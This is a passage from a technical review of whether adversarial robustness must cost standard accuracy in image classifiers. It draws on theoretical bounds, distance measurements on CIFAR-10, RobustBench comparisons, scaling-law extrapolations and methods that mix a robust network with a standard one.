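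Dohmatob and Scetbon repair gradient descent by rescaling the features to suit the attack, which changes how fast each coefficient grows. In this example, the second coefficient now grows 10,000 times as fast as the first, so early stopping leaves the first near zero. For any attack that limits a weighted Euclidean length, including this one, the repaired method again comes within a factor of 1.69 of the lowest AR. It is also close to optimal for attacks such as ℓ∞ when the features are uncorrelated, but it can fail for other combinations of norm and data.

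They therefore propose another estimator for arbitrary norms, which replaces AR, measured against the noiseless label, with the simpler expression (√SR + ε‖θ‖⋆)², where ‖θ‖⋆ is the dual norm of the coefficients. This expression is never below AR and at most about 11% above it. With unlimited data, the estimator's AR is therefore within about 11% of the lowest any linear predictor can achieve.

### A loss that unlimited data does not remove

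In October 2026, Kumano proved that adversarially trained linear transformers can lose standard accuracy even with unlimited data. A transformer is the type of network behind current language models, and a linear one uses a simplified attention step. The model receives labelled examples from a new task, followed by one unlabelled input, and predicts that input's label without changing its parameters.

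Each task has two equally common Gaussian classes, and tasks differ only by a random rotation of the inputs. Whether accuracy suffers depends on r, the number of different variances the noise has along those of its independent directions in which the class centres differ. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, r is 1.

Adversarial training with any positive ℓ2 budget reduces standard accuracy exactly when r is at least 2, as in the earlier example with one strong, noisy feature and one weak, precise feature.

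This loss is part of the frontier between standard risk and adversarial risk (AR). With at least r layers, adversarial training reaches the lowest AR that any classifier can achieve. When r is at least 2, the Bayes classifier weights the features differently and has a higher AR, so no classifier minimises both standard risk and AR.

Limited data also adds an estimation error. The excess AR is at most of order 1/√T + 1/N, where T is the number of training tasks and N here is the number of labelled examples per task. For a two-layer version with r of at most 2, Kumano proved that continuous gradient descent adds an optimisation error proportional to 1/s after training time s. More layers, tasks, examples and training time therefore remove the algorithmic part of the loss but not the fundamental part.

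Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with ordinary attention on pairs of image classes. On new classes from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. The theorem does not establish how much of that 10.4-point loss is fundamental, because photographs do not follow Gaussian distributions and the number of training tasks was finite.

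### Causes and remedies

Where a loss belongs to the frontier, a different method can only select another point on it.

| Cause | Does more data cure it? | Change of method that helps |
|---|---|---|
| Network too wide for the sample | Yes, if the width stays fixed | Narrower network |
| Shortest exact fit in noiseless regression | Yes, once there are as many examples as features | Ridge penalty or early stopping, for a partial gain |
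| Exact fit to noisy labels by a local rule | No, it makes AR worse | Averaging over neighbouring examples |
| Small sample and training attacks aimed at the signal | Yes | Smaller training budget or standard training |
| Training budget larger than the signal | No, SR rises because the loss is part of the frontier | Smaller training budget, at the price of a higher AR |
| Method unsuited to the attack's norm | No | Training against the right norm, or rescaling features before gradient descent |
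| Unequal noise variances under ℓ2 attacks | No, the loss is part of the frontier | None that minimises both risks |

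## Whether the two goals conflict on real images

If the classifier can be any function, the two risks can conflict only when a noticeable share of inputs lies close enough to the Bayes classifier's boundary for the adversary to push them across it. To find out whether photographs lie this close, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, took each image in four standard collections and computed its ℓ∞ distance to the nearest training image with a different label.

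| Collection | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Smallest distance between training images | Usual budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

In the first three collections, the distance between classes is 3 to 7 times the usual budget. In Restricted ImageNet, a selection of photographs in nine broad classes, it is 36 times the budget. These figures exclude a handful of images, mostly exact duplicates with contradictory labels.

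### A perfect classifier for separated classes

Yang and colleagues proved that if any two possible images of different classes are more than 2ε apart, there is a classifier with perfect standard and robust accuracy. The classifier finds the image closest to the input, among all images that any class could contain, and assigns that image's label.

An attack moves an image by at most ε, so the image stays within ε of its own class. By the triangle inequality, its distance from every other class is more than 2ε − ε = ε. The classifier is therefore correct for every permitted change, and both risks are zero. With the CIFAR-10 distances, an attacked image would be at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from any other.

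This classifier doesn't need a function that changes abruptly either, because the distance from an input to a class changes by no more than the input moves. The researchers trained some ordinary networks with access to the test images to check that they can represent something similar. On CIFAR-10, such a network reached 100% standard accuracy and 99.99% robust accuracy on those images.

They concluded that the tradeoff is not intrinsic to image classification and that current training methods cause it, particularly because they generalise poorly. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of the training images correctly but only 83.5% of the test images, while a standard network classified 93.8% of the test images correctly. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy was about 93% on training images and 43.5% on test images.

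On SVHN, dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, raised the standard accuracy of TRADES from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Since both rose, the network trained without dropout was not on the frontier. Standard training with dropout still had a higher standard accuracy, 96.7%. On CIFAR-10, the same version of TRADES gained only about one point of standard accuracy from dropout and stayed seven points below standard training.

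### Why a separated sample proves little

The theorem is about all possible images, whereas the table covers only the images in the collections. In high dimensions, the two can differ completely. For example, a collection could contain 60,000 pictures of pure noise, each with 3,072 values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and a label chosen by coin toss. Two such pictures are within 0.9 of each other only if all 3,072 pairs of values are, which has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, so almost certainly no two of the 60,000 pictures are that close. The sample looks extremely well separated, but no classifier can do better than guessing on a new picture.

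Yang and colleagues ran a version of this experiment for a different purpose. They gave the real images random labels and measured the distances again. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance fell from 0.212 to 0.125 between training images, and from 0.220 to 0.098 between test and training images. Both distances are still above 0.062, which is twice the budget. Random labels, which nobody could predict, therefore pass the same test as the real labels.

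On CIFAR-10, a test image is on average hardly closer to its own class than to the others, although the researchers took the fall in the smallest distance as a sign that images of different classes are farther apart than images of the same class. The average distance from a test image to the nearest training image with a different label is 0.479 with the real labels and 0.475 with random ones. With ten random labels, the nearest training image usually has a different label, so 0.475 is roughly the distance to the nearest training image of any class. A typical test image is therefore about 15 times the perturbation budget away from even its nearest training image.

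Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not imply that perfect accuracy and robustness are possible on the whole distribution. They argue that images of different classes may be close to each other, but so rarely that no such cases appear in the test sets, so high accuracy and robustness should still be possible. They add that anyone willing to treat the sample as representative of all possible images can conclude that perfect accuracy and robustness are possible.

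The first part of this answer fails for the noise pictures. A test set of noise is just as well separated as the training set, yet nobody could choose a classifier in advance that does well on it. The absence of close pairs shows that two randomly drawn images are rarely close, but it is weak evidence about whether an image of another class could exist near a given image. The second part assumes what the measurement was meant to establish.

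### Pairing images of opposite classes

A more refined approach is to work out how much adversarial risk the close pairs make unavoidable. Suppose a picture of a cat and a picture of a horse are within 2ε of each other. The picture halfway between them is within ε of both, so the adversary can turn either one into it. A classifier gives the halfway picture a single label, which is wrong for at least one of the originals.

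Given n pictures of cats and n of horses, we form as many such pairs as possible, using each picture at most once. If there are k pairs, every classifier makes at least k errors under attack, so its adversarial risk on these pictures is at least k/(2n).

Some classifier attains this bound. A theorem of Dénes Kőnig guarantees that some set of k pictures includes at least one from every close cat–horse pair. A classifier can accept errors on these k pictures and protect all the others, because no remaining cat is within 2ε of a remaining horse. For example, one cat close to 50 horses causes only one unavoidable error.

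For whole distributions, pairing becomes a problem of optimal transport, which seeks the cheapest way to move one distribution of probability onto another. Here, moving probability by up to 2ε is free, and moving it farther costs 1 per unit. If D is the lowest total cost of turning one class into the other, and the classes are equally common, then

lowest possible AR = ½ (1 − D)

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) proved this formula, and *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) gave a simpler proof. For two Gaussian classes centred at ±μ, the formula gives Φ(−m + ε), the same value as the threshold formula of Dobriban and colleagues.

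Bhagoji and colleagues applied the formula to 2,000 training images from each of two classes, which for CIFAR-10 were cats and horses (classes 3 and 7). Under ℓ∞ attacks, the lower bound on AR for CIFAR-10 stayed at zero up to a budget of about 0.2, more than six times the usual budget. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the bound was almost always zero until the budget reached 0.5, where it jumped to one half because the adversary can then turn every image into the same uniform grey.

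Under ℓ2 attacks, trained networks did worse than the bound, and the gap widened as the budget grew. The gap was especially large on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training stopped converging at a budget of 1.5. Pydi and Jog found an ℓ∞ bound of zero for CIFAR-10 cats and dogs up to a budget of 40/255, five times the usual 8/255.

These zeros have the same weakness as the measured distances. For the noise pictures with random labels, the sample would also give a bound of zero, although the lowest possible AR is one half. On average, the lowest possible AR is lower on a sample than on the true distribution, because the best classifier for a sample can fit its chance features. A positive bound would therefore be informative, but we should expect a zero whether or not the two goals conflict. Pydi and Jog caution that the bound for the true distribution may not be zero at high budgets.

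Replacing each image with a Gaussian distribution centered on it gave positive lower bounds on AR, including 25% on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 3. But the standard deviation in each of the 3,072 dimensions was half the average distance between images of the two classes, so a typical noise vector is about 28 times as long as that distance. The bound therefore applies to images dominated by noise and is weak evidence about ordinary photographs.

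Even a positive lower bound on adversarial risk (AR) for photographs would not show that the two goals conflict. For example, two equally common Gaussian classes with m = 1 have a lowest possible AR of 30.9% at ε = 0.5, but the same classifier minimises both standard and adversarial risk.

### Estimates that allow for ambiguous labels

Some photographs don't contain enough information to determine their label. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) includes a picture that looks like a cat but could be a dog seen from behind. Such pictures make some errors unavoidable, and an adversary may be able to alter other pictures so that they become ambiguous too.

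*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) estimates how much a classifier's ordinary errors limit its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. If a classifier errs on 8% of images, an adversary succeeds on those images and on any others it can push into the region of errors. Zhang and Evans searched for a region that contains 8% of the test images and grows as little as possible when widened by 8/255. This gave an upper limit of about 90% on robust accuracy.

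Real classifiers err more often on images that people disagree about, not on an arbitrary 8% of images. Zhang and Evans scored each test image as 1 minus the share of people who chose the official label, plus the share who chose the most popular alternative. The score averaged between 0.17 and 0.23 for the mistakes of leading robust networks and less than 0.1 for all images. When they required the region of errors to have an average score of at least 0.17, the limit on robust accuracy fell to about 82%. The best network at the time reached 66%, so even the stricter limit left 16 points unexplained.

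The limit is only an estimate, because a better search might find a region that grows less. It applies to classifiers with a standard error of at least 8%. A lower standard error allows a higher robust accuracy, so the limit is no reason to sacrifice standard accuracy.

A second experiment suggests that ambiguous pictures account for only a small part of the robust error. The researchers had one robust network skip the 2% of test images with the highest scores. Its standard accuracy on the rest rose from 89.7% to 90.3%, and its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. The network had failed under attack on nearly all the skipped images, but attacks still succeeded on about 40% of the rest.

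Zhang and Sun calculated a lower maximum for certified robust accuracy, the share of images for which a program can prove that no permitted change causes an error. They estimated each class's distribution from the CIFAR-10 images, spread it evenly over the permitted changes and calculated how much the classes then overlap. Their maximum is 67.49%, compared with 62.84% for the best certified training method in 2023. The follow-up *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) describes the requirement that predictions agree with those for neighbouring images as an additional source of irreducible error.

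However, the formula behind this limit does not hold for every classifier. It counts every input near the boundary between the spread-out classes as an error, but a classifier may put its boundary elsewhere or have none. In Dobriban and colleagues' example with a 20% minority class and ε = 0.5, the formula implies that no classifier has an AR below 21.1%. But always predicting the majority class gives an AR of 20%, and the best threshold gives 18.6%.

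The overlap between the estimated distributions also depends heavily on how widely the estimation method spreads each image, because the images are so far apart in 3,072 dimensions. So although 67.49% is close to the best result so far, this is weak evidence that certified training is near a fundamental limit.

### What counts as an error after an attack

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Adversarial risk is usually defined by comparing the prediction on the changed input with the original label, even if the change alters the true class. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, distinguishes this definition from two others. One compares the prediction with the true class of the changed input, and the other compares it with the classifier's own prediction on the original input. Liu warns that confusing these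 definitions leads to claims that only appear to contradict each other.

The choice can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. In the striped task of Zhang, Yu and colleagues, every input is within ε of a stripe with the other label. The risks under attack in this task are as follows.

| The prediction on the changed input is wrong if it differs from | Bayes classifier | Always +1 |
|---|---|---|
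| the original input's label | 1 | ½ |
| the changed input's true label | 0 | 1 |
| the classifier's prediction on the original | 1 | 0 |

Under the second definition, the two goals do not conflict if every input has one true label and any function is allowed. Pydi and Jog note that the function that assigns the true labels then has zero adversarial risk at any perturbation budget. A learner may still fail to find that function, so this definition does not rule out an algorithmic tradeoff.

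The usual definition remains popular because the second requires the true label of every changed image, and datasets label only the originals. The two definitions agree when the changes preserve the true class. Zhang and Evans use the second definition, so their 82% is comparable with ordinary robust accuracy only if changes of 8/255 do not alter the class.

### A loss that follows the true probabilities

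*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) extends the argument about definitions from classes to class probabilities. Training a network usually means fitting probabilities, such as a 90% chance that a picture shows a cat. Let p(x) be the true class probabilities for an input x and q(x) the network's. Standard training makes q(x) close to p(x). Adversarial training searches for the permitted input x′ at which q(x′) is farthest from p(x), and so trains the network to give the same probabilities throughout the neighbourhood of x.

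Suppose two pictures are equally common, an adversary can change either one into the other, and the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 for one and 0.7 for the other. The loss is the absolute difference between the network's output and the true probability for the original picture. A network that outputs the true probabilities has an average worst-case loss of 0.2, because the adversary can always switch to the other picture. A network that outputs 0.8 for both has a loss of 0.1, so the usual robust loss is lower for the network with the wrong probabilities.

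Pang and colleagues propose a loss, SCORE (self-consistent robust error), which compares q(x′) with p(x′) instead. The true probabilities then have a loss of zero, and the network that outputs 0.8 twice has a loss of 0.1. With unlimited data, minimising this loss gives the same predictor as standard training.

SCORE is hard to minimise directly because nobody knows the true probabilities at the changed inputs. But if the loss is a proper distance, the triangle inequality ties it to the usual robust loss R:

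|R − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ R + C

Here C is the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget, averaged over inputs. Lowering R lowers the upper limit on SCORE, so adversarial training is useful at first. Once R falls below C, lowering it further raises the lower limit, because the network becomes smoother than the true probabilities. In a one-dimensional simulation, C was about 0.12. SCORE fell for roughly the first 100 training steps and began to rise when R fell below C.

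For image classifiers, Pang and colleagues kept the usual comparison with the original label but measured the difference with squared error instead of the customary Kullback–Leibler divergence. This improved leading adversarial training methods against AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks. Trained with a million extra images from a generative model, their networks ranked at or near the top of a public leaderboard for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at the time.

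These results show that the usual loss was not the best one for the purpose, which suggests an algorithmic tradeoff. They do not test whether the fundamental tradeoff has disappeared, because the networks were not trained to minimise SCORE itself and the leaderboard counts errors against the original labels.

Changing the loss also cannot remove a conflict between SR and AR under the 0–1 loss. The example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 has no such conflict, because "cat" is the best answer for both pictures. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the Bayes classifier answers "cat" for the first picture and "not cat" for the second. It has an SR of 40% but an AR of 100%, while always answering "cat" gives 50% on both. Predicting the true probabilities is perfect by SCORE's measure here, but someone who needs to recover the original label after an attack still has to choose between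 the two classifiers.

### The measurement that would decide the matter

One could measure how often photographs resemble this last example without estimating a distribution in thousands of dimensions. A photograph is exposed if a possible photograph of another class lies within 2ε of it, including the same picture with a different correct label. Even if a classifier got every exposed photograph wrong, it could still classify the rest correctly under every perturbation of size up to ε, as in the theorem about separated classes. The lowest possible AR is therefore at most the share of exposed photographs. Since SR never exceeds AR, the SR of the most robust classifier is also at most that share.

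On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, Raghunathan and colleagues measured an SR of 4.8% after standard training and 12.7% after adversarial training. If at most 4.8% of photographs are exposed, some classifier has the lowest possible AR and an SR of at most 4.8%, so none of the 7.9-point increase is fundamental. For the whole increase to be fundamental, at least 12.7% of photographs would have to be exposed. Each would need a counterpart of another class within 16/255, which is less than a third of the smallest distance between classes in the CIFAR-10 training set.

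Larger collections of photographs are unlikely to settle this, because close pairs may be missing from any sample of feasible size. An experimenter would instead have to take new photographs and search within 16/255 of each for a picture that people accept as an ordinary photograph of something else. The search would have to look for changes that alter human judgement, because changes that fool a network usually don't. Repeated failures by strong search methods would make a fundamental loss of 7.9 points hard to defend, though they would not prove that no such picture exists.

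## What robustness costs in trained image classifiers

Papers on adversarial training usually compare a new robust network with earlier robust ones, so readers rarely learn how accurate a standard network would have been. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for all 186 robust networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that measures robust accuracy with the attack suite AutoAttack. It compares each network's standard accuracy with the best published result for the same dataset and with that of a standard network of the same architecture (arrangement of layers).

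| Dataset and budget | Robust networks | Mean standard accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean loss against the best standard network | Mean loss against a matched architecture | Same, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
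| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The matched comparison, with mean losses of 3.5 to 17.5 points, is more useful here because the best standard networks often have newer architectures and far more training data, so the loss against them has several causes.

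The 17.5 points for CIFAR-100 look too high because Bunzel apparently measured the losses against a CIFAR-10 accuracy. Bunzel found no published standard accuracy for WideResNet-70-16, a large network common in this field, and substituted that of the smaller WideResNet-40-8, which reaches 95.34% on CIFAR-10. The most robust CIFAR-100 network has a standard accuracy of 75.1% and a listed loss of 20.2 points, which add up to about the same figure. Against the comparable WideResNet-28-10, which reaches 80.75% on CIFAR-100, the loss would be 5.6 points.

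Of the 184 architecture matches, 94 are approximate. The reference accuracies also come from different training recipes, and about a quarter of the robust CIFAR networks under ℓ∞ attacks had extra training data. These differences can make the loss in standard accuracy look smaller than it is. The most robust CIFAR-10 network under ℓ2 attacks has a slightly higher standard accuracy than its reference (95.5% against 95.3%), but the reference is a smaller network.

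Averages over all years also understate recent progress. The mean standard accuracy of robust ImageNet networks rose from 60.3% for those published in 2020 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in the benchmark reaches 93.6% standard accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy.

That network dates from 2024, as do the newest entries on the leaderboard. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed a 2024 network of the same architecture as first on CIFAR-10. Other recent work reports gains on smaller networks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes an add-on that raises a small network's robust accuracy by 5.0 points under a combination of attacks, while modestly lowering its standard accuracy. Small networks start from much lower accuracy. In comparisons reported in *Robust Alignment*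 (2026), two earlier methods give a small network about 81% to 82% standard accuracy and 49% to 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Better training may remove part of these losses. Any standard accuracy that it regains without lowering robust accuracy cannot have been a fundamental loss.

### Stopping before the end

Standard networks usually keep improving during long training, or at least do not get worse. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that the robust error of robust networks on new images eventually rises, which they call robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, this error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the robust error on the training images kept falling. On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, the robust error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

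The remedy is to set aside some training images and keep the version of the network that does best on them under attack. With 1,000 images set aside, the version kept for a small network had a robust error of 46.9%, close to the 46.7% of the best version at any point in training.

With early stopping, plain adversarial training matched several years of apparent progress. Its robust error was 42.3%, compared with the 43.4% reported for TRADES under the same attack. TRADES had also benefited from early stopping, and its error rose from 44.1% to 50.6% when Rice and colleagues ran it to the end. Penalties on large weights and several ways of altering the training images did no better than early stopping. Only adding unlabelled data, as in robust self-training, clearly helped, lowering the robust error to 40.2%.

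Early stopping improves standard accuracy too. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained a network for 400 passes through the CIFAR-10 data. The network was best after 86 passes, with 84.4% standard and 54.6% robust accuracy. By 400 passes, these had fallen to 82.2% and 44.9%. The training loss kept falling, so the drop in accuracy was due to estimation error.

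### Generated images and larger networks

Wang and colleagues then removed nearly all of the overfitting by adding artificial training images. They generated these with a diffusion model, a program that turns random noise into realistic pictures, trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. For the runs with a million artificial images, they generated five million and kept the 20% that a standard classifier rated most typical of each class.

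The network and the number of training steps stayed the same in all rows below.

| Generated images | Standard accuracy, best | Standard accuracy, end | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 82.6% | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 100,000 | 88.2% | 87.5% | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 500,000 | 90.8% | 90.6% | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 91.1% | 90.9% | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 50 million | 91.2% | 91.2% | 64.5% | 64.5% |

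The same network reached 92.4% standard and 67.3% robust accuracy when trained with 20 million generated images, larger batches and six times as many images processed in total. Bunzel lists a standard accuracy of 96.0% for this architecture, so the loss in standard accuracy fell from 11.4 to 3.6 points while robust accuracy rose by 13 points. At least 7.8 of the original 11.4 points were therefore not fundamental, even for this one architecture. The remaining 3.6 points may underestimate the current loss, because the standard network was trained without generated images.

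The diffusion model was trained only on the original 50,000 photographs, so those photographs and the assumptions about images built into the model were enough to recover most of the lost accuracy. The quality of the generated images also mattered a great deal. Training with a million crude images, made with 5 diffusion steps instead of 20, gave only 88.9% standard and 57.8% robust accuracy.

Training with TRADES still involved a tradeoff when generated images were used. With a million of them, raising the weight of the TRADES penalty from 2 to 5 lowered standard accuracy from 92.5% to 91.1% and raised robust accuracy from 62.3% to 63.4%. Raising the weight further to 8 lowered both.

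Larger networks also improve both standard and robust accuracy. With a million generated images and the same training schedule, going from WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16 raised standard accuracy from 91.1% to 92.0% and robust accuracy from 63.4% to 65.5%. On CIFAR-100, the gains were 2.2 and 3.0 points. Rice and colleagues had earlier found that the lowest robust error fell as networks got wider, although robust overfitting occurred at every width. The harm from excess width that Hassani and Javanmard found in two-layer networks does not appear in these comparisons.

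### How far scaling could go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how much further such gains could go on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images, using generators of varying quality and TRADES with a fixed weight of 5. They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images:

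L = 6.69/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, and E is what remains. Both B and E depend on a score q for the distance between generated and real images, where 0 means a perfect generator and the best one they had scored 1.65:

B = 9.89 · (1 + q)^(−0.28)

E = 0.48 · (1 + q)^0.16

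Robust accuracy is about 1.26 − 0.75L, where L is the loss. The largest network in the study had 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million images. The formula gives the following values for that network and for larger training runs.

| Network and data | Loss L | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 366 million parameters, 500 million images, q = 1.65 | 0.70 | 74% |
| Ten times as many of each | 0.64 | 78% |
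| No limit on either, q = 1.65 | 0.56 | 84% |
| No limit on either, perfect generator | 0.48 | 90% |

The largest network reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% standard accuracy, a record at the time. But halving the first term takes about 18 times as many parameters, and a hundredfold increase in computation raises robust accuracy by roughly four points. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

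The fit also showed that earlier researchers had used their computation inefficiently. The previous record network had 267 million parameters and was trained on too few images for its size. With the same computation, a network with 79 million parameters and more training images raised robust accuracy from 70.7% to 71.6%, with almost no change in standard accuracy.

### People looking at attacked images

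A ceiling near 90% would make sense if some attacked images no longer matched their labels. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues showed the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled their best network to three members of their team and to the language model GPT-4. The three people identified 64% of the images on average, and GPT-4 identified 44%. If people identified all the remaining attacked images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

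The researchers counted an image as valid if one judge recognised it with high confidence or at least two of the four judges got it right. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the judges and the network chose the same wrong class. For instance, the attack had given a picture of a horse the features of a dog. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%.

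The 90.5% is not a measurement of human robust accuracy, because the attacks were computed against a network. An adversary who could compute what fools a person would do more damage. On the other hand, about 3 of the 9.5 points of human error would have occurred without any attack. The sample is also very small, with only three judges, all from the same team.

Still, about 2.8% of all test images have an altered version within 8/255 that most of the judges took for a specific other class. So attacks at this budget sometimes change what people see, which the distances between photographs in a dataset could not show. The altered picture may not be one a camera would ever produce, however.

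### What the ceiling says about the frontier

The predicted ceiling is for WideResNets trained with TRADES on images from a few generators. If that method falls short of the frontier even with unlimited data, as gradient descent does in Dohmatob and Scetbon's regression example, then the constant E includes the shortfall. Another method could exceed the ceiling, so the fit cannot rule out higher robust accuracy.

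It is better evidence for what is possible. If the extrapolation is right, some large network has a robust accuracy near 90%. The frontier then reaches an adversarial risk of about 10% or lower, with a standard risk no higher than the adversarial risk at that point.

However, the extrapolation is long, since the loss has to fall from 0.70 to 0.48. The result also depends on the formula. A second formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to the same experiments has a constant of 0.52, which corresponds to a ceiling of about 87%. The agreement with the human figure may be partly a coincidence, since that figure depends on which network the attack targeted.

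The fit predicts a single loss in which standard and robust performance have fixed weights, so one could not determine the size of the tradeoff even from an exact ceiling on robust accuracy. One would have to repeat the experiments with other weights to find out how much standard accuracy a classifier could keep at a given robust accuracy.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) examined 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times as much data lowered the attack success rate by 3.2% on average, and a tenfold larger model lowered it by 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on far more data, which agrees with the finding that data quality matters. But the study used random changes, masks, altered objects and shifts in style as attacks and did not search for the worst change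 within a budget, so it does not test the 90% ceiling.

### Mixing a robust and a standard network

One can also improve the tradeoff without training anything new. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, combine the outputs of a robust and a standard network. Each network assigns a probability to every class, and the combined classifier uses the weighted average

(1 − α) · standard + α · robust

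with α of at least one half. They first round the standard network's output so that its favourite class gets probability 1. The standard network then casts a vote of fixed size, and it wins unless the robust network prefers another class by a margin of more than (1 − α)/α.

With α = 0.8, this margin is 0.25. If the standard network predicts "dog" and the robust network assigns probability 0.5 to "cat" and 0.4 to "dog", the combined prediction is "dog". If the robust network instead assigns 0.7 to "cat" and 0.2 to "dog", the combined prediction is "cat", however an attack has changed the standard network's output.

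This works because robust networks tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. The standard network can therefore correct the robust network's low-confidence mistakes on ordinary images, while the robust network's confident answers outweigh the standard network's under attack. Bai and colleagues widen the difference in confidence with a simple formula with three adjustable numbers, which they choose, along with α, using 1,000 images.

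| Dataset | Robust network alone: standard / robust accuracy | Mixed | Standard network alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% / 71.1% | 95.2% / 69.7% | 98.5% / 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.2% / 42.7% | 83.1% / 41.8% | 91.4% / 0% |
| ImageNet | 78.9% / 59.6% | 81.5% / 58.5% | 86.2% / 0% |

On CIFAR-100, mixing raises standard accuracy by 7.9 points and lowers robust accuracy by 0.9 points. Choosing at random between the two networks would raise standard accuracy by only 0.3 points for the same loss of robust accuracy. Because mixing lowers robust accuracy slightly, the robust network alone could still be on the frontier. If it is, the frontier is very flat there, and one can recover most of the lost standard accuracy with little loss of robust accuracy.

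Part of the gain comes from data, because the standard networks were trained on large additional datasets. A fairer test mixed two TRADES networks trained on CIFAR-10, one with no robustness penalty and one with the usual penalty. On 1,000 test images, the mixtures had a better tradeoff than TRADES networks trained with penalties in between. A single TRADES network as large as the two combined did no better than one of the original size. Varying the penalty in TRADES therefore does not give the best achievable tradeoffs, which is another reason to doubt that the limits of TRADES apply to every method.

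Testing results like these requires a careful attack, because rounding the standard network's output leaves no useful gradient for the attacker to follow. Bai and colleagues gave the attacker a smooth substitute for the mixed classifier. Letting the attacker also bypass the confidence formula lowered the measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 43.0% to 41.8%. A gradient-free attack then found no more vulnerable images, so the remaining robustness is probably real.

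### Added pixels that carry no information

In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off* (February 2026), Bai, Wang and colleagues raised standard accuracy and examined the effect on robustness. They inserted rows and columns of constant pixels between the real pixels of each CIFAR-10 image. With this change, the standard accuracy of a network trained without an adversary rose from 90.47% to 95.63%.

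They then let an adversary change all pixels, including the inserted ones, by up to 8/255. Robust accuracy was zero. But when they reset the inserted pixels to their constant value after the attack, the network correctly classified 86.25% of the images attacked by AutoAttack. The attack had concentrated on the inserted pixels. The network had been trained only with those pixels at their constant value, so nothing had kept its output from changing sharply when they changed.

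The researchers interpret this as a geometric explanation of the tradeoff, in which higher accuracy comes with steeper slopes in unused directions. The experiment is weak evidence for that, because the original network had a robust accuracy of 0.01% and so had almost no robustness to lose. The gain in standard accuracy may also have a simpler cause. The network's first layer skips every other position, which discards much more detail in a small image than in an enlarged one, and Bunzel lists 93.02% for an ordinary network of this type.

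The recovery to 86.25% does not show that the network is robust either, because the attacker did not know about the reset. An informed attacker would perturb only the real pixels, not the inserted ones. A simpler attack reduced accuracy to 60% despite the reset. With other spacings of the inserted pixels, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to between 0% and 36% in the worst cases.

The sensitivity to the inserted pixels, however, is clearly not a fundamental loss. These pixels are the same in every image and carry no information about the label, so reacting to them does not help a classifier. Resetting them before classification removes the sensitivity and leaves standard accuracy unchanged at 95.63%.
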